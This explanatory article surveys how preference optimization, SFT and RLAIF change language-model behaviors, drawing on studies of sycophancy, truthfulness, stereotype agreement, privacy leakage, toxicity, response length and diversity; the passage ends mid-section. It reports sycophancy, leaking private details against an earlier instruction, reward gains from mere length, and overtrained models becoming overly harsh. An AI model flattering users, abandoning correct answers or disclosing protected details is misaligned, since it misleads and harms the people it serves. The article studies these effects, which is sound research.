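# Why preference optimization changes some behaviors much more than others in the same model

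## What preference optimization does and how a change in behavior is measured

Preference optimization is a stage in training AI language models. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better one in each pair. Training then makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and most leading chat models since then have been trained with some form of it.

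A single run of preference optimization can change some of a model's behaviors a lot, leave others almost the same, and make a few worse. Proposed causes include how often the model already showed the behavior, what the training signal can detect, how the responses in each pair differ, and links between behaviors inside the model. Testing these explanations requires a clear account of what the training optimizes and an agreed way to compare how much different behaviors changed.

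### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

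In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses and learns the question-and-answer format. Preference optimization usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after SFT. Many developers then add verifiable-reward RL, reinforcement learning scored by automatic checks such as unit tests. The Tülu 3 recipe of late 2024 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for verifiable-reward RL.

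Preference optimization is harder to isolate in newer training recipes. The last stage of DeepSeek R1 (2025) combined, in one run, reasoning problems that have checkable answers and rewards learned from preferences. Some 2026 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, were distilled from more than ten separately trained specialist models. Such a model may have no two checkpoints that differ only by preference optimization. Smaller open models are much easier to study. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the checkpoints and data from every stage, from pretraining through SFT and preference optimization to verifiable-reward RL.

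### One pair of responses through the formulas

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow a real pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chat responses. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One response was only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second.

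Call the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, its reward, and that only the difference between the two rewards matters:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa response has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma response 0.5. With a difference of 1.5, the formula gives an 82% chance that an annotator picks the Ramaphosa response. Raising both rewards by the same amount would leave that probability unchanged, so comparisons measure only how much better one response is than the other.

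In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. They typically take a language model, swap its output layer for one that returns a single number, and train it to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. With the rewards above, the South African pair contributes a loss of 0.20. Had the reward model scored the two responses the other way round, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push the scores apart in the right direction.

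The reward model then grades the language model's own responses. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the reference model, the checkpoint at which preference optimization starts. RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

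The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards odd responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in early systems, maximizes the objective. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make the high-scoring ones more likely.

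This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To make the probabilities sum to one, the right-hand side is divided by a number $Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The ideal outcome of RLHF is therefore the reference model with its responses reweighted. Suppose the reference model gives the Zuma response four times as often as the Ramaphosa response. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward difference of 1.5 multiplies the odds in favor of Ramaphosa by $e^{3}$, about 20, so the optimal model gives the Ramaphosa response about five times as often as the Zuma response. With $\beta = 1.5$, the factor is only $e$, about 2.7, and the optimal model still gives the Zuma response about 1.5 times as often as the Ramaphosa response.

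Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the equation around, so that the reward becomes a function of the model's own probabilities: $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs. Let $g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which training has so far raised the log-probability of response $y$. The loss on one pair is then

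$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, which repeatedly samples new responses. It keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and $\beta$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one further. The lost probability must then go to responses outside the pair.

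A falling DPO loss also doesn't prove that the model now favors the preferred response. In the example with $\beta = 1.5$, the loss on the South African pair falls from 0.69 to 0.20 at the optimum, yet the model still gives the Zuma response more often. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze the general case, which arises whenever the reference model favors the rejected response by more than the reward difference divided by $\beta$ can offset. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough to avoid this. But they acknowledge that when it isn't, RLHF ends with the same ordering, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. Under either method, the way to find out what a model does after training is to sample its responses and count how often it gives each one.

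In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI model instead of a human picks the better response in each pair, and the optimization is otherwise the same. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF with RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models on preference datasets with either the original human labels or labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to the SFT model 71% of the time, and preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant on either task. The gap was larger for harmlessness, where evaluators judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's and 64% of the SFT model's.

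### A behavior as a rate

In this kind of research, a "behavior" is a statistic of a model's responses, such as that harmless rate. To measure how often a model agrees with a user's false claim, a researcher writes prompts that each contain a false claim, collects responses, marks each response as agreeing or not, and reports the share that agree.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a behavior as a yes-or-no property of a response. For any single prompt, the model has some probability of producing a response with that property. A benchmark score averages this probability over many prompts, so a score of 50% could mean that the model agrees half the time on every prompt, or that it always agrees on half of the prompts and never on the others. Jones and colleagues also found that many prompts have nonzero probabilities below 1%. Even a prompt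 that nearly always draws a refusal can yield harmful instructions after enough attempts. A test that takes one response per prompt will often miss such a behavior.

The score also depends on the grader and on which responses the researcher excludes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, through the training of three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it protects the self-image of someone who asks for advice. Other language models graded the responses. On the opinion benchmark, the researchers excluded responses that took no clear stance, so the scores of two checkpoints can be based on somewhat different sets of prompts.

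### Larger on which scale?

Suppose preference optimization raises one behavior from 1% to 2% of responses and another from 50% to 60%. The second change is ten times as large in percentage points, but the first is larger as a ratio, because the first behavior doubled while the second grew by a fifth.

A third scale uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rate of the behavior. On this scale the move from 1% to 2% is again the larger one, at 0.70 against 0.41, but the gap is much narrower than the gap between the ratios. The table also includes two steps that Yang and colleagues measured in Tülu 3 8B on the opinion benchmark.

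| Change | Percentage points | Ratio | Ratio for the opposite behavior | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | +1 | 2.00 | 0.99 | +0.70 |
| 50% to 60% | +10 | 1.20 | 0.80 | +0.41 |
| Tülu 3, base to SFT: 72.1% to 84.8% | +12.7 | 1.18 | 0.54 | +0.77 |
| Tülu 3, SFT to DPO: 84.8% to 92.0% | +7.2 | 1.08 | 0.53 | +0.72 |

In percentage points, SFT did far more than DPO to make Tülu 3 side with its users, but in log-odds the two steps had nearly equal effects. The fourth column also shows a flaw in ratios, which depend on how the researcher words the behavior. If agreement rises from 1% to 2%, it doubles, but non-agreement falls by only about 1%. The change in log-odds is the same size for both, with opposite signs.

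Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how many bad responses users will see. Over a billion requests, a rise from 1% to 2% means ten million more of them. Log-odds are usually better for comparing how strongly training acted on two behaviors. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, points out that plain probabilities barely register changes near 0 or 1, and that reweighting two outcomes by fixed factors adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever they start. The KL-penalized optimum reweights outcomes in this way. Probabilities near 0 can be common. In the moral-judgment data of *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), the models gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of items, and shifts there were negligible in probability but still meaningful on a logarithmic scale.

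Log-odds also have weaknesses. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, and rare behaviors take many samples to measure precisely. With 500 responses from each checkpoint, a rise from 50% to 60% is about three times its standard error, but a rise from 1% to 2% is only five extra responses, which could easily be chance. Detecting that rise as reliably would take about 3,000 responses per checkpoint. Also, the log-odds of a benchmark average differ from the average of the log-odds on each prompt, so the near-equal steps in Tülu 3 suggest, but don't establish, that SFT and DPO pushed the model by similar amounts.

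### Which models a study compares

A size of change also needs a starting point, and studies choose different ones. Three comparisons are common, and they answer different questions.

Comparing a base model with the final model measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this comparison for six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and adds the intermediate stages for the three whose developers released them. The combined effect can badly misrepresent what preference optimization did. In SmolLM3, a small open model, Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy towards advice-seekers rose from 41.2% in the base model to 74.5% in the final one, but the preference stage lowered it from 76.6% to 74.2%. Base models have not been trained to use the chat format, so for this benchmark the researchers gave them a plain question-and-answer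 prompt and scored only their coherent responses. Some of the measured increase may come from this change of format.

Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the preference-trained checkpoint isolates the effect of preference training, provided no other training stage came between them. On the opinion benchmark, Olmo 3 7B rose from 79.6% after SFT to 93.5% in its final version, but only 2.2 of those 13.9 points came with DPO. The other 11.7 came during the verifiable-reward RL that followed. The order of stages also varies. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread*, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so its DPO did not start from the SFT checkpoint. Published model lineages need checking too. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in seven model lines, used one base, one SFT and one preference-trained or otherwise aligned checkpoint per line. For SmolLM2, the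 released SFT model's listed parent is not the base model that the study tested.

Comparing preference datasets means training the same starting checkpoint on different pairs or labels, as Lee and colleagues did with human and AI labels. This is the comparison that can show whether the content of the data drives a change, provided both runs use the same algorithm. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) used a synthetic preference dataset with controlled values and found that different preference-optimization algorithms led to different values in the trained model even on identical data. The comparison also needs the SFT checkpoint as a baseline, because a difference between the two trained models does not show whether one dataset raised the behavior or the other suppressed it.

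## Which behaviors move most, least or the wrong way

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tracked five behaviors through the training of four models, which shows how differently behaviors can respond to the same data. The models are small and old. Three are Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth is Llama-7B. The data were about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which crowdworkers chose between two chatbot responses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the preferred responses, then ran PPO and DPO separately from the resulting checkpoint.

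### Five behaviors under one dataset

Moral judgment improved. The researchers took 983 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as peeking at another student's exam, and asked each model whether the action was morally wrong. The base models missed 56.8% of the wrongs on average, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Part of this gain came from SFT and the rest from the preference stage.

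Agreement with stereotypes moved further, and in the wrong direction. The model had to say whether it agreed with each of 1,152 statements about 24 demographic groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, whether the last stage was PPO or DPO, and SFT caused most of the rise. The log-odds rose by at least 1.8, compared with a change of about 0.7 for the missed wrongs.

Both results may come from a greater tendency to say yes, which has little to do with ethics or prejudice. Both tests end with the words "Between Yes and No, I choose". "Yes" is always the correct answer in the moral test, because every item describes a wrong action, and always the biased answer in the stereotype test. A model that only became more likely to say yes would do better on the first and worse on the second. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the stereotype result arises because helpfulness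 data make a model more inclined to agree with users. But they did not ask the moral question about innocent actions, which would have distinguished better judgment from a habit of saying yes.

Truthfulness fell by about a quarter of its starting value, mostly during SFT. The test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, with four or five answer options per question.

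Privacy leakage rose by about 12%, and it was the only one of the five behaviors that changed mainly in the preference stage. In the privacy prompts, the user gives the model a personal detail such as a phone number, tells it to keep the detail private, and then asks for it. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to pairs about helpfulness, which reward complying with the latest request but don't train the model on why the earlier instruction matters.

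Toxicity barely changed, rising slightly after SFT and falling slightly after PPO or DPO, often within the error bars. The researchers measured it by sampling five continuations for each of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings and keeping the worst score from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The training data may explain the small change. The classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. SFT imitates the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while the preference stage pushes the model away from responses that were only slightly more toxic overall.

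A flat result could also mean that training was too weak. The PPO learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 200 times lower for the two largest models than for the smallest. Training did have some effect on them, since Llama-7B's responses to the toxicity prompts became more predictable at each stage. Still, because the four models had such different settings, their average is a rough guide to any one of them.

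Li and colleagues also used influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to each shift. These functions approximate how a result would change if one example had counted for more. For truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B, a small number of SFT examples accounted for most of the estimated effect. Because of the cost, they did not check this estimate by retraining the models without those examples.

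### InstructGPT: truthful answers up, toxicity flat

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, gave a different result on truthfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes scores for the GPT-3 base model, an SFT model, a PPO model, and a second PPO model whose training also included ordinary pretraining text. These are the scores at 175 billion parameters:

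| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers, TruthfulQA | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
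| Entropy on Winogender (lower means more biased) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Reading comprehension, SQuADv2 with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

The first two rows compare the model before and after the preference stage. After SFT, about half of its answers were true, but almost half of those true answers were uninformative. After PPO, nearly every true answer was also informative. The rate of answers that were both true and informative rose by 2.1 in log-odds, more than any of the average shifts in moral judgment that Li and colleagues measured.

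These are automatic scores, and OpenAI's human raters saw a smaller improvement. The gain also depended on the prompt. When OpenAI told the PPO model to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, only 38.2% of its answers were both true and informative.

Differences in method make the disagreement between Li and colleagues and OpenAI less direct. Li and colleagues asked models to pick an option from a list, while OpenAI scored free answers, and the two teams used different preference data on models of very different sizes. Li and colleagues also traced most of the decline they measured to SFT. Neither result supports a general rule that preference optimization makes models more or less truthful.

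As in the Pythia models, toxicity hardly changed when the prompt gave no instruction about it. But PPO made the model much more responsive to instructions about toxicity. When the prompt asked for biased output, toxicity rose from 0.256 in the SFT model to 0.427 after PPO. A test with only neutral prompts would not have shown this increase.

Winogender tests for bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A model with no preference between them has the highest entropy. Entropy fell sharply in the SFT model, partly recovered after PPO, and returned to GPT-3's level in the model with pretraining text, so comparing only that last model with GPT-3 would miss both changes. The OpenAI team cautioned that low entropy might only mean that a model is more certain in general, whether or not its choices match a stereotype.

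The differences between the SFT and PPO columns only approximate the effect of the preference stage, because OpenAI started PPO from a different SFT variant than the one in the SFT column. That variant was trained for two passes over the example responses, with some pretraining text mixed in.

In the last row, PPO lowered the reading-comprehension score from 65.9 to 52.0, and mixing in pretraining text restored it. A heavier KL penalty, which limits overall drift but does not protect any particular skill, didn't work as a substitute. When OpenAI raised the penalty to 100 times its default in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the losses on SQuADv2 and another reading test remained.

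### Longer responses, fewer different ones

Response length rose in all three settings that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three kinds of preference data:

- On WebGPT, long answers to general questions with human labels, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- On Stack, technical answers ranked by their upvotes, it grew from 203 to 257. These responses were already close to the length limit.
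- On RLCD, conversations with automatically generated preferences, it grew from 59 to 94.

To see how much had improved besides length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into bins of similar length and compared rewards within each bin. Improvement within bins made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer responses.

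The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Against the SFT model, the length-trained model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models judged the comparisons in place of human annotators, and they may have favored long answers.

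Length did not explain everything even here. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those responses were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered training away from padding and towards more descriptive answers.

Responses become less diverse, and in most measurements SFT reduces diversity more than the preference stage does. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tracks this through the training stages of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers sampled ten responses per prompt at each stage, then used a separate base model to measure how surprising a response was with the others in context, and discounted incoherent text.

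On 150 general instructions, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after verifiable-reward RL. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop and DPO for about a fifth. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, DPO's share was nearly a third. The paper gives a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO drop on the general instructions but describes that drop as significant. The p-value looks like a misprint, because the average drop was large compared with its variation across prompts.

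The division between stages doesn't hold for every model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another open training pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT, and then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO.

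The training data can matter more than the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards on different data. They measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between 16 responses to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The Think version, whose SFT data came from two reasoning models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 4% at DPO. The Instruct version lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Its SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and restored some of the lost diversity, leaving more for DPO to remove.

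Some of the drop in diversity is harmless, because a model that gives fewer wrong answers also gives fewer different ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part of the drop from the rest on tasks with checkable answers. When they compared only correct responses, 38% of the decline remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

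### Where AI feedback differs from human feedback

Changing the source of the preference labels had its clearest effect on harmlessness. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. For each pair of responses, the model used one of 16 written principles to choose the less harmful response. Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness.

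These assistants differed in more than the use of AI labels. The constitutional model began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint fine-tuned on responses that a model had critiqued and revised, whereas the RLHF models began from a pretrained model. The crowdworkers were also told to prefer refusals that gave a reason over evasive ones. The older human data behind the RLHF model had probably rewarded evasion, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the model's score in the later stages of training.

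In the same experiments, an RLHF model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. Constitutional models overtrained on AI labels became too harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to unrelated answers.

Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiments offer a cleaner comparison because only the source of the labels differed. When evaluators compared the RLAIF and RLHF models, they preferred RLAIF 50% of the time on summarization and 52% on helpful dialogue. However, RLHF raised the log-odds of a harmless response by 0.6, while RLAIF raised them by 1.4.

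Close agreement with human judgments does not explain this advantage, since the AI labels matched the human ones on about 72% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 78% on summarization. The AI labels may have helped because they were more consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but little biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. A model can learn a sound rule efficiently from consistent labels, but it will learn the labeler's consistent mistakes just as efficiently.

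*HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic RLAIF increased how often people preferred the model's responses but lowered the share they found satisfactory. The paper traced the decline to AI labels that were less accurate on certain kinds of task, which left the reward model poor at judging whether an answer was correct.

There is little newer evidence comparing RLAIF and RLHF directly. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still rely on Lee and colleagues' experiments to conclude that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue. Both the labeling models and the trained models have improved enormously since those experiments, so the size of the harmlessness gap could be quite different in current systems.

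### Does preference training change only style?

In *Lecture 9* of a course based on his RLHF textbook, Lambert recalls that RLHF had a reputation around 2023 as "just style transfer". The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the strong version of this view. It holds that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only selects a format and tone.

The length results support the claim for the models that Singhal and colleagues studied, because rewarding length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement. Yang, Li and Holtzman found further evidence by having the base model Llama-3-70B write responses, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a single word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of a response, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. They conclude that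 alignment mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings, such as "Sure", that lead into predictable text the base model could already produce.

That experiment provides little evidence about preference optimization specifically, because the small model had also been through SFT. It also measured how predictable the text was, not whether it was true, safe or useful.

Other results are hard to describe as style. Revealing a phone number after an instruction to keep it private is a different action from withholding it, whatever the tone. InstructGPT's increase in true and informative answers is also a change in content. Lambert notes that DPO improved Tülu 3's math, coding and instruction following over its SFT checkpoint. He also quotes a 2023 report on the Qwen models in which DPO pleased human raters but lowered benchmark scores.

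Karouzos and colleagues found that over the whole of training, the Think version of Olmo 3 became more varied in its wording on story prompts, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is nearly the reverse of a purely stylistic change, which would have made the wording more uniform and left the range of meanings alone.

The hypothesis is better supported on where the knowledge comes from. The KL-penalized optimum only reweights responses that the reference model could already give, and Olmo 3's math results are consistent with this. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved at least 94% of a set of grade-school math problems, about as many as the trained versions. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. SFT and reinforcement learning contributed to that gain along with DPO,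 but the gain shows how much reweighting can matter to a user who gets only one answer.

The table below lists the main shifts. Their sizes are on different scales, so for most rows you can compare direction and stage but not magnitude.

| Behavior | Direction | Size | Main stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing moral wrongs | Improved | 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT and preference stage | Li and colleagues |
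| Agreeing with stereotypes | Worsened | Under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT | Li and colleagues |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | Worsened | Down about 25% | SFT | Li and colleagues |
| Leaking private details | Worsened | Up about 12% | Preference stage | Li and colleagues |
| Toxicity, small models | Flat | Often within error bars | None | Li and colleagues |
| True and informative answers | Improved | 27.1% to 75.2% | Preference stage | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
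| Toxicity when told to be biased | Worsened | 0.256 to 0.427 | Preference stage | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Reading comprehension | Worsened | 65.9 to 52.0 without pretraining text | Preference stage | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Response length | Rose | Up 27% to 130% | Preference stage | Singhal and colleagues |
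| Diversity, OLMo-2 7B | Fell | 0.481 to 0.329 (SFT) to 0.286 (DPO) | SFT | *I've Seen How This Goes* |
| Semantic diversity, Olmo 3 7B | Fell | SFT 62% or 38%; DPO 4% or 23% | SFT, with DPO's share depending on the data | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Harmless responses | Improved | 64% to 76% (RLHF) or 88% (RLAIF) | Preference stage | Lee and colleagues |
| Summaries preferred to SFT's | Improved | 73% (RLHF) or 71% (RLAIF) | Preference stage | Lee and colleagues |
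| Helpful dialogue preferred to SFT's | Improved | 64% (RLHF) or 63% (RLAIF) | Preference stage | Lee and colleagues |

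## How much of the change belongs to supervised fine-tuning

In the small models that Li and colleagues trained, SFT caused most of the rise in stereotype agreement and most of the fall in truthfulness. If SFT usually changes behaviors that much, it leaves less for preference optimization to change. Sycophancy is a good test case, because researchers have mostly blamed it on preference training. Human raters often prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices could learn to agree too much.

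### Sycophancy at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. The developers used DPO for the preference stage of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method, anchored preference optimization, for SmolLM3. The table gives the percentage of responses that the graders marked as sycophantic.

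| Behavior | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protecting an advice-seeker's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
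| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT score is at least 92% of the score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered sycophancy in four others and made no difference in one, so the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. SFT had much larger effects in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, where it raised the self-image score by 31 and 27 points and the opinion score by 8 and 13. SmolLM3 had an extra training stage on reasoning data between its base and SFT checkpoints. That stage brought its opinion score up to 96.1%, and SFT then lowered it to 91.8%.

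The 92% figure somewhat overstates the role of SFT because it includes sycophancy that the base model already had. The opinion score of Olmo 3's base model was 88% of the preference-trained model's. On the first benchmark, all three models were less sycophantic after SFT than as base models, although SFT raised SmolLM3's rate from the 24.5% it had after the extra stage.

The largest exception is Tülu 3 on opinions, where DPO added 7.2 points. Most of that increase came from philosophy questions, where SFT had barely changed agreement and DPO raised it from 77.2% to 90.4%.

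Some of the increase came after the preference stage. Most of Olmo 3's rise in agreement with users' opinions came during verifiable-reward RL, when agreement on political questions went from 75.2% to 93.0%. It isn't obvious why automatic checks would reward agreeing with a user's politics. In Tülu 3, the same kind of stage added at most 1.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. SmolLM3's last step was to merge the weights of the preference-trained model with those of a checkpoint specialized in long documents. This involved no training, and the rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 5.4 points.

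Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. From each final model they extracted a "sycophancy direction", the average difference in internal activations between answers that side with a user and answers that don't. They then measured how strongly samples of training data activated it. Per example, preference data activated it about as strongly as SFT data in SmolLM3, more strongly in Olmo 3 and less strongly in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, so Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposed them to far more sycophancy.

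Exposure is a poor predictor of what a model learns from DPO, however, because DPO trains the model on the difference between the two responses in a pair. In all three families, the chosen responses activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones. The direction was also less reliable in Olmo 3, where adding it to the model's activations raised sycophancy in open-ended responses by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3.

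### Opposite changes under one average

Small overall changes in the table can hide larger changes within individual subjects. At Olmo 3's DPO stage, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose by 3.3 points overall, but it rose by 6.6 points on math questions and fell by 4.5 points on medical ones.

The self-image score is an average of four measures, and it leaves out two that moved much further. Both use posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in these posts the community had decided that they did. DPO raised the share of Olmo 3's responses that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered the share that accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. The reported average rose by 4.0 points. In Tülu 3, that average fell slightly, although the share of responses to the same posts that avoided direct guidance rose from 67.2% to 82.8%.

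SmolLM3 changed most when the prompt asked for a one-word verdict on these posts. The model cleared the poster of blame 81.7% of the time after SFT and 54.2% after the preference stage. Some of that drop came from unreadable answers, which count as non-sycophantic and rose from 10.9% to 17.4%.

The table omits the first benchmark's counterpart, in which the user pushes the model from a wrong answer towards the right one. On math questions, DPO raised the share of these corrections that Tülu 3 accepted from 43.3% to 73.5%, while the share of correct answers that it abandoned fell from 27.6% to 23.0%. The model became much better at telling good objections from bad ones, but a sycophancy score alone measures only the smaller change, the fall in abandoned correct answers.

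### How the test changes the answer

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object to the answer. Eleven of the objections, such as "Are you sure?", named no other answer, while six more named a specific wrong one.

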